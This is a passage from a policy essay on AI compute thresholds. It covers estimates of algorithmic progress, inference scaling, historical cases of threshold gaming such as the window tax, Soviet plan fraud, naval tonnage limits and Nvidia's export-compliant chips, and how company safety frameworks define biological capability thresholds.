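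Governments can respond by lowering the registration threshold, but this weakens the best answer to the privacy objection, which is that ordinary people and small organisations would hardly notice the rules. Heim and colleagues are right about that for a threshold of 760 or 1,000 chips. A threshold of 16 chips would bring university departments, hospitals and start-ups into the registry and give inspectors thousands of small sites to visit.

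## Allowing for algorithmic progress

How large a cluster can be and still be harmless depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and that amount keeps falling as researchers improve network designs, training text and training methods. In 2029, a training run of 10^26 operations will produce a much stronger model than it does today.

### Effective compute and the ageing of a threshold

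Analysts put physical compute and better methods on one scale by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × g^t

Here g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and t is the number of years since a reference date. If g is 3, a run of 10^26 operations two years from now is equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^26 operations today. Dividing by g^t instead gives the compute a future developer would need to match a model from the reference date. The table shows these values for a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

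| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Falls below 10^25 | Falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month | 4 years 2 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 7 months |

California's threshold would stop covering new models of this strength almost immediately, and Europe's would stop one to two years later. After that, a developer would eventually be able to train one without exceeding the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

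Chips get cheaper over the same period. Renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million today. If the price of an operation halves in two years, matching today's model will then cost about $8 million at the 3-fold rate and $2 million at the 6-fold rate.

A legislature could write the correction into the law, so that the threshold fell by a factor of g each year. But an error in g compounds. If the law assumed 3 and the true value was 6, the threshold would be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. Published estimates of g differ by much more than a factor of two.

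### Measuring the yearly gain

For a while, estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold in 2025, and a study of open models' prices found about 3-fold.

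Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got 6-fold. They first needed a scale of capability that worked across many years, because most benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a curve in which each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute:

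capability = k × ln(compute) + b

In this equation, k is how much a model gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Across these generations, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

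The weak point is k, which depends on only twelve models. The Llama 2 generation alone implies a gain of 4-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50. Their equation also assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally, an assumption they lacked the data to test.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did test it and found that it fails for the most important advances. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They also compared it with an LSTM, the kind of network many language researchers used before transformers. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements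 they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100-fold. An earlier study had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

Much of the missing progress appeared when they made the models bigger. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating that trend to 2023 training budgets gives about a 350-fold reduction in compute. Including the other improvements brings the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88 percent of that total. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and the multipliers are sensitive to how fast the LSTM improves with scale.

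Neither study separates the effect of better training text from that of other improvements. Patel and Han (2026) did so in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one public model recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The scores were noisy, and public recipes leave out whatever the leading companies keep secret.

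At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. For each level, it draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and the estimate depends on how the lines are averaged. It forecasts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

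### Why the estimates disagree

The low figures come from small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han. Both teams trained models with at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and did not study post-training. The high figures, from Ho and colleagues and the MIRI analysis, are based on the scores of finished products, which developers had already trained to follow instructions and, in many recent cases, to reason.

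The MIRI analysis also tracks only the most efficient models, and it takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, which doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The figures therefore understate the compute behind a small model trained on a larger one's output. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for a similar reason.

The MIRI approach is still right for some purposes. Someone trying to copy last year's best model will train on its output, so a regulator worried about copying should include the compute this saves. To predict how much stronger the models from next year's largest training runs will be, a regulator needs the gain at the frontier, which could be much smaller.

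The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends even on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so against that baseline the yearly growth is zero. A law that adjusted its threshold for algorithmic progress would have to name the baseline algorithm.

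The dependence on scale matters when setting a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if there is enough training compute to use them. Gundlach and colleagues add that an improvement may look modest in a small test, so researchers without large runs might never discover its value. If they are right, a cap would slow the algorithmic progress that makes it outdated, and the table's last column is too pessimistic.

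The finding on data suggests the opposite. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Developers working under a cap would have a strong incentive to select their data carefully. A cap at 10^24 could therefore become outdated more slowly or more quickly than a threshold at 10^26, and the drafters would have to leave a margin for both possibilities.

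### The fall in OpenAI's loss

These estimates are of little use for 2026, when the pace of pretraining at OpenAI changed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are the models before post-training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. OpenAI measured this loss on a sample of its own code held out of training.

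METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that g rose sevenfold, because loss falls both when a developer trains a larger model and when it improves its methods, and the curve alone does not show how much each contributed. The steep part also covers less than a year.

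The steep line may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once to a series of larger runs. The timing fits, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model nicknamed Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. If so, the line is a poor forecast, because a company can use up a backlog only once. This explanation is plausible enough that a legal formula should not include a sevenfold speed-up based on this curve.

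The measurement has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts, and that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Newer models also train more heavily on code, so a test made of code could overstate their ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured open models on web text, code and miscellaneous text and found that the choice hardly affected the results, which partly eases this concern.

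Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time through post-training and reasoning, and Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A regulator who estimated progress from loss alone would have wrongly concluded at the end of 2025 that it had almost stopped.

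In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with loss falling faster than before while two indices of general capability stayed on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output when answering. If so, improving the base model and improving how much a model benefits from thinking longer are partly separate achievements, and a single yearly gain cannot describe both.

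### Gains after pretraining

Ivanov's data on 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, give a rough idea of how much progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. When base models were equally good, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

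Part of that half comes from reinforcement learning, which counts towards a model's training compute. The rest comes from extra computation when the finished model is used, either to reason for longer or to try many answers and keep the best. No training threshold counts this extra computation. Epoch AI found the two hard to separate because developers adopted both within the same few months. It saw a speed-up on every measure but one, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of that kind, so the average gain may overstate progress on some abilities and understate it on others.

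Ord gives a rule of thumb for computation at the time of use in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pretraining + 0.7 × extra powers of ten in use

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computation for each answer would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The 0.7 comes from studies in which using ten times the computation per answer improved performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. Across that range, the same model would perform like one trained with 10^26 to 10^28 operations. A model at MIRI's cap could therefore match one at California's threshold or well above it.

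The total compute needed to extend answers this way depends on how often somebody does it. Ord roughly estimates that a model of GPT-4's class trains on about 10 trillion tokens and gives answers of about 1,000 tokens. An answer ten thousand times longer would be 10 million tokens. Since generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on one, that answer uses about a three-millionth of the pretraining compute. This would be too expensive for a company to do for every customer, but an attacker could afford it for one important question.

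Extra computation helps most on tasks where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. It therefore helps more with finding a flaw in a computer system than with growing a pathogen, where much of the difficulty is manual laboratory work. Methods also reach a point where more computation stops helping, although OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

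Developers can also use the computation used to run a model to improve it permanently. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the network searched through thousands of continuations before each move, and the developers trained it to predict what the search would choose. They then repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days it played at about the level of a human professional without any search. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models but could stall early. The European Commission's counting rule would probably include the computation used for the searching but not for the attacker's 10-million-token answer.

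Ord considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy use. That would catch more of the models that matter, but officials would have to decide which ones qualify. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that a growing number of researchers think training thresholds remain useful for initial screening, but that governments also need rules for the computation that models perform when they are used.

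### Spread and the frontier

Falling training costs might seem to make a compute threshold useless within a few years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it might keep part of its value. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h turns money into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two effects. The access effect lowers the price of any given performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises what any given budget can achieve, including the largest budget.

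New abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first at the companies that spend the most and reach smaller developers later, while the leaders develop stronger ones. A high threshold can keep identifying the leaders, where new dangers appear, even though it no longer covers every model with an ability that was alarming three years earlier.

Pilz and colleagues list several things that could change this picture. If an ability has a ceiling, so that further improvement makes no practical difference, followers catch up completely. Some dangerous abilities may appear first in cheap specialised models. Leaders can also widen their advantage by spending more each year and keeping their methods secret.

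Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that leaders stay ahead. Ivanov compares the best open models, which gain 13.3 points a year, with the frontier as a whole, which gains 16.6. At those rates, the open models fall another 3.3 points behind each year, or about two and a half months of frontier progress, but they still eventually pass any fixed level of ability. The comparison is weaker evidence about small developers, because some of these open models have up to a trillion parameters and come from well-funded companies.

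Methods also spread among the leaders. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps the same advance reached Anthropic about a year later. Others credit the later speed-up to AI agents that help with research, and the public data are too sparse to settle the question.

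The claim that a threshold identifies the leaders has held up less well, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. Anthropic may still be among the largest users of computation, counting its experiments and its customers' use, but the threshold applies to a single training run. Pilz and colleagues anticipated that secret methods would strengthen large investors. They did not discuss how well a threshold would work if one of those investors used such methods to train with less computation.

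To deal with abilities that have spread, Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the delay beforehand to prepare defences, perhaps with the help of the leaders' stronger models. The length of the delay depends on g. A group that can afford a hundredth of the leader's training run has to wait about four years if g is 3, two and a half years if it is 6, and 18 months if it is 20, the rate in MIRI's forecast. There is no delay if the developer publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them. In biology, the attacker's advantage may also be so large that a stronger model is little help to the defender.

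## Anticipating how developers will respond to the line

Developers will know exactly where a compute threshold is, and some will change their plans because of it. This problem is separate from algorithmic progress, which would make the threshold outdated even if no developer had heard of it. Records of how people responded to similar thresholds show how large the response can be and how often it consists of false reporting.

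### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart meant real patterns, not coincidences. A real pattern can still depend on the institutions of the period the data come from. Most of the data linking compute to ability come from years when developers had little legal reason to use less compute, or to report less.

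The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics. He argued that the more officials rely on a statistic, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity they are trying to monitor. In an American experiment in Texarkana, contractors earned more if pupils' test scores rose, so they taught the pupils the answers.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both men and describes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break.

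Regressional Goodhart occurs even when developers are honest. If a measure equals the goal plus some noise, selecting the cases that score highest on it also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. A compute threshold likewise catches models trained wastefully as well as powerful ones. Mertens and colleagues traced 32 percent of the variation in scores to compute, which implies a simple correlation of about 0.57. A model two standard deviations above the mean in compute would therefore, on average, be only about 1.1 above the mean in performance. A regulator can allow for this by expecting a model's performance to be less extreme than its compute.

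In extremal Goodhart, the measure moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a gale stronger than it was designed for. The formulas linking compute to ability come from developers who could usually buy more chips. A cap at 10^24 operations would push developers to get far more out of each operation than they have needed to so far, and the formulas could badly underestimate the ability of the models they build.

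Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Compute and ability rise together partly because the richest laboratories buy the most chips and hire the best researchers. A cap restricts only the chips, so ability may fall by less than the correlation suggests.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's, such as a developer who plans a training run to finish at 9.9 × 10^24 operations because the EU's duties start at 10^25. Economists have measured this kind of response in detail.

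### Windows and employees

From 1747, an English household with nine windows paid no window tax, but one with ten paid sixpence a year on every window. The tenth window therefore added 60 pence to the bill, a jump that economists call a notch, while the eleventh added only six.

In *The Window Tax*, Oates and Schwab (2015) examined tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. They found that 18.8 percent of the houses had nine windows, while 4.2 percent had eight and 4.2 percent had ten. The number of houses also spiked at 14 and 19 windows. All three spikes were just below points where the tax rate rose.

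In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so the comparison is not perfect, but it is hard to think of another reason why so many southern houses would have exactly seven windows.

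These people obeyed the law and lived in darker houses. Oates and Schwab used a simulation to estimate that, for households that stopped at a notch, the harm from the missing windows equaled 62 percent of the tax they paid, on top of the tax itself. Across all households, the figure was about 13 percent.

French firms face a similar notch at 50 employees, where they must set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) found a large pile-up of firms with 49 employees and a shortage of firms above that. It estimated that the rules burdened firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would, and that the total loss was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

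Their main employment figures came from firms' own tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. Many firms had therefore grown past the threshold but reported a size below it.

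Underreporting worked because unions and employees often had no figure to go by except the declared one. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared number of employees passed 49. Garicano and colleagues had checked their estimates against payroll data and got similar results, since most of their estimated cost comes from a general shortage of larger firms and not from the spike. The cost to the French economy is therefore still in dispute, but the spike seems to have been mostly a result of underreporting.

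A pile-up of reported training totals just below 10^25 could likewise mean that developers are doing smaller training runs or that they are underreporting, since counting compute involves choices that give them some room to do so. A regulator needs a second record that the developer doesn't write, such as a cloud provider's log of chip hours, and it has to use that record. The French authorities did not use payroll data to enforce the 50-employee rules, even though the state had the data all along.

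### When the people who could object also benefit

A second record is less useful if the person keeping it benefits from the same lie. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) used formerly secret court and party records from 1943 to 1962 to study false reporting by Soviet managers. The plan created a sharp cutoff, because a factory director who fell 1 percent short in a month could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary.

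Where Harrison could measure the fraud, it covered an average shortfall of 25 percent of the plan in the court cases and 22 percent in the party's investigations. These cases were probably more serious than the typical one, since somebody had chosen them for trial or for Moscow's attention. Emigrants had told earlier researchers that small deceptions were common and large ones rare.

In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly plan, but it didn't finish the work until 15 September. That left 44 percent of the September plan undone at the end of the month. The regional party found out and told the director to catch up quietly. The factory then reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of its September plan. When it won a prize in a national competition, its workers began to grumble.

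In the Soviet meat campaign of 1959 and 1960, the party leader in Riazan province promised enormous deliveries, and other provinces followed. Officials counted the same meat several times as it circulated between provinces, and farms slaughtered so much livestock that later deliveries were bound to fall. The Riazan leader shot himself when the scandal broke.

A factory's customers knew when goods had not arrived, so the fraud needed their cooperation. Local party officials, whose own careers depended on the plan, often cooperated too. The average party investigation involved five people.

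An AI treaty could create the same problem if each government reported the compute its own laboratories used. A government that wants its companies to win is in much the same position as the party officials in Cheliabinsk. A cloud company that owns a share of the developer it supplies has a milder conflict of interest. Inspectors from a rival country would be harder to recruit into a fraud, which is a strong argument for accepting their intrusion.

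### Warships under a tonnage limit

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no new battleship would exceed 35,000 tons. They also limited each navy's total battleship tonnage, with Britain and the United States allowed 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could build.

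For battleships, the cap mostly worked as intended. The five navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and began no new battleships for about ten years, except two British ones that the treaty allowed.

Competition moved to cruisers, and the legal maximum of 10,000 tons became the normal design. Few earlier cruisers had been close to that size, but all five navies now built ships of about 10,000 tons. Naval architects also worked around the treaty's definitions. Its tonnage figure left out fuel, for example. A ship counted as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it out of the national total. The London treaty of 1930 closed that gap before the ship was finished.

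The London treaty also limited total cruiser tonnage, with separate allowances for ships with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the *Mogami* class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in mountings that the navy could later replace with 8-inch ones. The navy replaced them once the treaties had lapsed. A developer could similarly release a model below a threshold and make it more capable afterwards, which is a good reason to keep counting compute after release.

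Some navies lied about the size of their ships. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons, and the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect them. But an extra tenth or so on a cruiser barely changed the balance between navies. Japan's refusal to keep accepting a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's did far more damage to the limits, which expired at the end of 1936.

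The experience of limiting warships by weight is fairly encouraging for a compute cap, with one large reservation. Ship designers could save some weight by welding instead of riveting, but a ship with heavy guns and thick armour still had to be heavy. AI developers have much more to gain from improving efficiency under a cap, because their more efficient models can get many times as much out of each operation as their less efficient ones.

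### The chips Nvidia built to fit

Regulation of AI hardware has already been through a full round of rule, response and revision. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was calculated in essentially the same way as the total processing performance in the 2026 remote-access rule.

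Nvidia's A100 was only just over the line, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but a link speed of 400. In March 2023 it confirmed that it had modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both modified chips were legal, and Nvidia was open about them.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
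|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

It was sensible for the government to measure link speed, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them idle. But engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its staff worked hard on the software that moved data between them.

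In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The department also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of one large one. Less powerful chips needed at least a notification if they scored 2,400 or more and were dense enough.

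Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. This time buyers gave up much more performance, since an H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of an H100's speed. But its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters a lot for running a finished model, and the rule did not measure it. The government extended the licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025, then began granting licences a few months later.

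The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing whichever condition was easier to fail. California's SB 1047 also required a model to meet both its compute and cost conditions. Requiring only one condition would remove this choice but cover more harmless products. Nvidia adapted within weeks, but the government took a year to respond. Chips sold in the meantime remained in use, just as a model released for download remains available after a rule changes.

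### Gaps in rules about training

Rules about training leave similar loopholes. Most exist because a law applies to a single unit, such as one building or one model, and a developer can spread the work over several.

Some rules apply to each data centre or cloud provider separately. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, objects that a customer check triggered at a published amount of compute lets evaders work out how much they can use at each facility. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, notes that President Biden's order required reports on large clusters only if they were in a single data centre, while SB 1047 used the same figures without that condition. A better rule would put the duty on the developer and count all the compute behind a model, wherever the chips are. Regulators could then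 check the developer's total against reports from providers.

Decentralised training, in which distant data centres work on one model, makes such a run harder to notice but does not change how much compute counts under the law. Ball thought it unlikely that millions of home computers would ever train a frontier model. The machines must keep exchanging updates, and the speed of light in fibre limits how fast they can. But large companies have reason to spread training over several sites, because it is easier to find two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten in one. The methods will therefore improve regardless of the law. In late 2024 a start-up, Prime Intellect, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the simple formula, this training took 6 × 10^22 operations, or 6 percent of the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

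The European Commission has decided not to count a larger model's training compute toward the total for a model distilled from it, which gives developers another way to avoid the threshold. Harned notes that a company might train a model above 10^25 operations, never offer it in the EU, and sell only the smaller distilled model there. The Commission can partly address this by designating a model on the basis of its abilities.

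The Commission's strict rule for merged models doesn't obviously cover separate models that work together, which may not count as a single model. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models improved on one another's answers and together outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test used software to predict which answers people would prefer, so it is poor evidence about dangerous abilities. Still, nobody had trained anything new, so there was no training run to count. A legislature that wants to cover such combinations has to regulate the whole deployed system.

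Developers will be drawn to any work that a rule leaves out. If a cap covers training but not the running of finished models, they will put more effort into running them, much as the navies put theirs into cruisers. A law can list the stages it covers, but the list will always be somewhat out of date. Tax codes often add a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement if its main purpose was to escape the tax. An AI law could do the same for a training run that a developer had split artificially, but the authorities would need a way to show the developer's purpose.

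### Telling avoidance from thrift

A low compute total is not by itself evidence that a developer is trying to stay under a regulatory threshold, because developers try to use less compute anyway, as Ball observed in 2024. Hyperdimensional reported a rumour that OpenAI had made the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it served to customers 80 to 90 percent smaller than the originals. The cost of running a model for millions of people would be enough to explain such a reduction.

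The window tax suggests three signs that a developer is avoiding the line. The first is compute totals that stop just short of 10^25, since a developer that is merely saving money has no reason to stop there and its totals should fall on either side. The second is totals that move when legislators move the line. The third is spending more money than necessary, for example on a slower or clumsier method whose only advantage is that it doesn't count under the law.

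A developer whose planned run is slightly above the line can stay below it with little loss of performance. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would cost about $15.4 million at the rental price used earlier. If the duties above the EU's line would cost the developer another $2 million, cutting the run by a tenth would save $1.5 million in computing and all of the $2 million. On the average relationship that Mertens and colleagues found, the cut would lower a test score of 50 percent to about 49. A developer planning 10^26 operations would have to cut its run tenfold, which would lower the same score to about 31 percent. Pile-ups just below the line should therefore consist mostly of models that would otherwise have been slightly above it.

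The estimates in Epoch AI's database are too rough to reveal a spike in the number of models just below the line. Even a "confident" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3 either way. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model that used 9 × 10^24 operations has a 44 percent chance of appearing above 10^25. Errors this large would hide a spike by spreading it across both sides of the line. The absence of a visible spike is therefore not evidence that developers are honest, and an apparent spike might come from an analyst's rounding. The Commission could run a much better test because it can demand developers' own totals, but the French case shows that it should first compare them with chip records.

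Anthropic's low compute totals for 2026 look more like thrift than an attempt to avoid California's threshold. By its own account, many of its models were well below the threshold, whereas a company trying to avoid it would probably stop just below it. But a company could have both motives.

### How much gaming a rule can tolerate

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a rule doesn't have to catch everyone. If the largest developers are too far above the line to get below it, the regulator still sees the most powerful models and misses only a few marginal ones. Ball, a critic of thresholds, accepts that they are a reasonable way to identify the models the four largest companies will train over the next couple of years.

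The reply is right about models near the line, and a regulator that worries about those just below it should have set a lower threshold. Legislators can also reduce the jump in duties at the line. If developers only had to notify the regulator at 10^25, and the expensive duties arrived in stages above that, few would redesign a training run to avoid notification.

Developers complying with a cap can be expected to cluster just below the line, as navies did with the 10,000-ton cruisers. Enforcers should worry about false compute totals and about capabilities that come from work the cap doesn't count. They can also tolerate less evasion than enforcers of a transparency law, which can still work if a few reports are missing. If a treaty is meant to prevent even one catastrophic model, a single successful evader may defeat it.

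The reply is weakest in assuming that the largest developers will stay above the line. Anthropic's models probably fell below California's line without Anthropic trying to avoid it, so a regulator prepared only for cheating would have missed them.

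## Writing and testing capability thresholds

A rule based on what models can do would have covered Anthropic's low-compute models and left out large models that turned out to be harmless. AI companies have used capability thresholds in their own safety policies since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with the idea and counts twelve companies that have published such a policy. California now requires its largest developers to have one.

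To write a capability threshold, drafters describe a harm, identify the ability that would make a model likely to contribute to it, choose tests for that ability, set a score, and attach a safeguard that applies once a model reaches that score.

### One biological threshold in three frameworks

The table compares one threshold across Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The threshold concerns models that could help people with modest skills or resources make a biological weapon. The harm and ability entries for Google DeepMind use the wording of its framework's September 2025 version.

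| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic damage from a chemical or biological weapon | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm "at severe scale" |
| Ability | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Giving novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Helping people with low to medium resources in set scenarios |
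| Tests | Not fixed in advance | Automated tests and deeper expert studies | Early-warning evaluations |
| Pass mark | A judgement | A judgement | An alert level, then a judgement |
| Safeguard | Filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, protection against theft | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Security controls and a safety review before general release |

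The first step leaves out smaller harms. A model that helped somebody poison a dozen people would not cross any of these thresholds, though it might break other company rules. OpenAI also requires a danger to be measurable, among other criteria, before tracking it in this way. That is sensible because thresholds have to be tested, but a danger without a good test may not get a threshold.

In the second step, the drafters have to imagine a particular attacker. Anthropic imagines someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree. The drafters also have to choose what to compare the model with. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline of what was available in 2021. If it compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, a model as dangerous as its rivals would add no risk and so would never cross the threshold.

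Small changes in wording can matter as much as changing a compute threshold. Anthropic's second, higher threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet it, a model would have to let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do what otherwise required one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant extra help but do not meet the new threshold.

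The new wording is defensible, since a good textbook also "significantly helps" and the new test is more specific. Anthropic also disclosed the change in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). But the company raised the threshold when its models may already have reached the old one. There is also no way to measure how far the threshold moved from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute", as there would be if a legislature raised a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27.

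The third and fourth steps are the least settled. Tests range from written questions about laboratory work to trials in which people attempt the work. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

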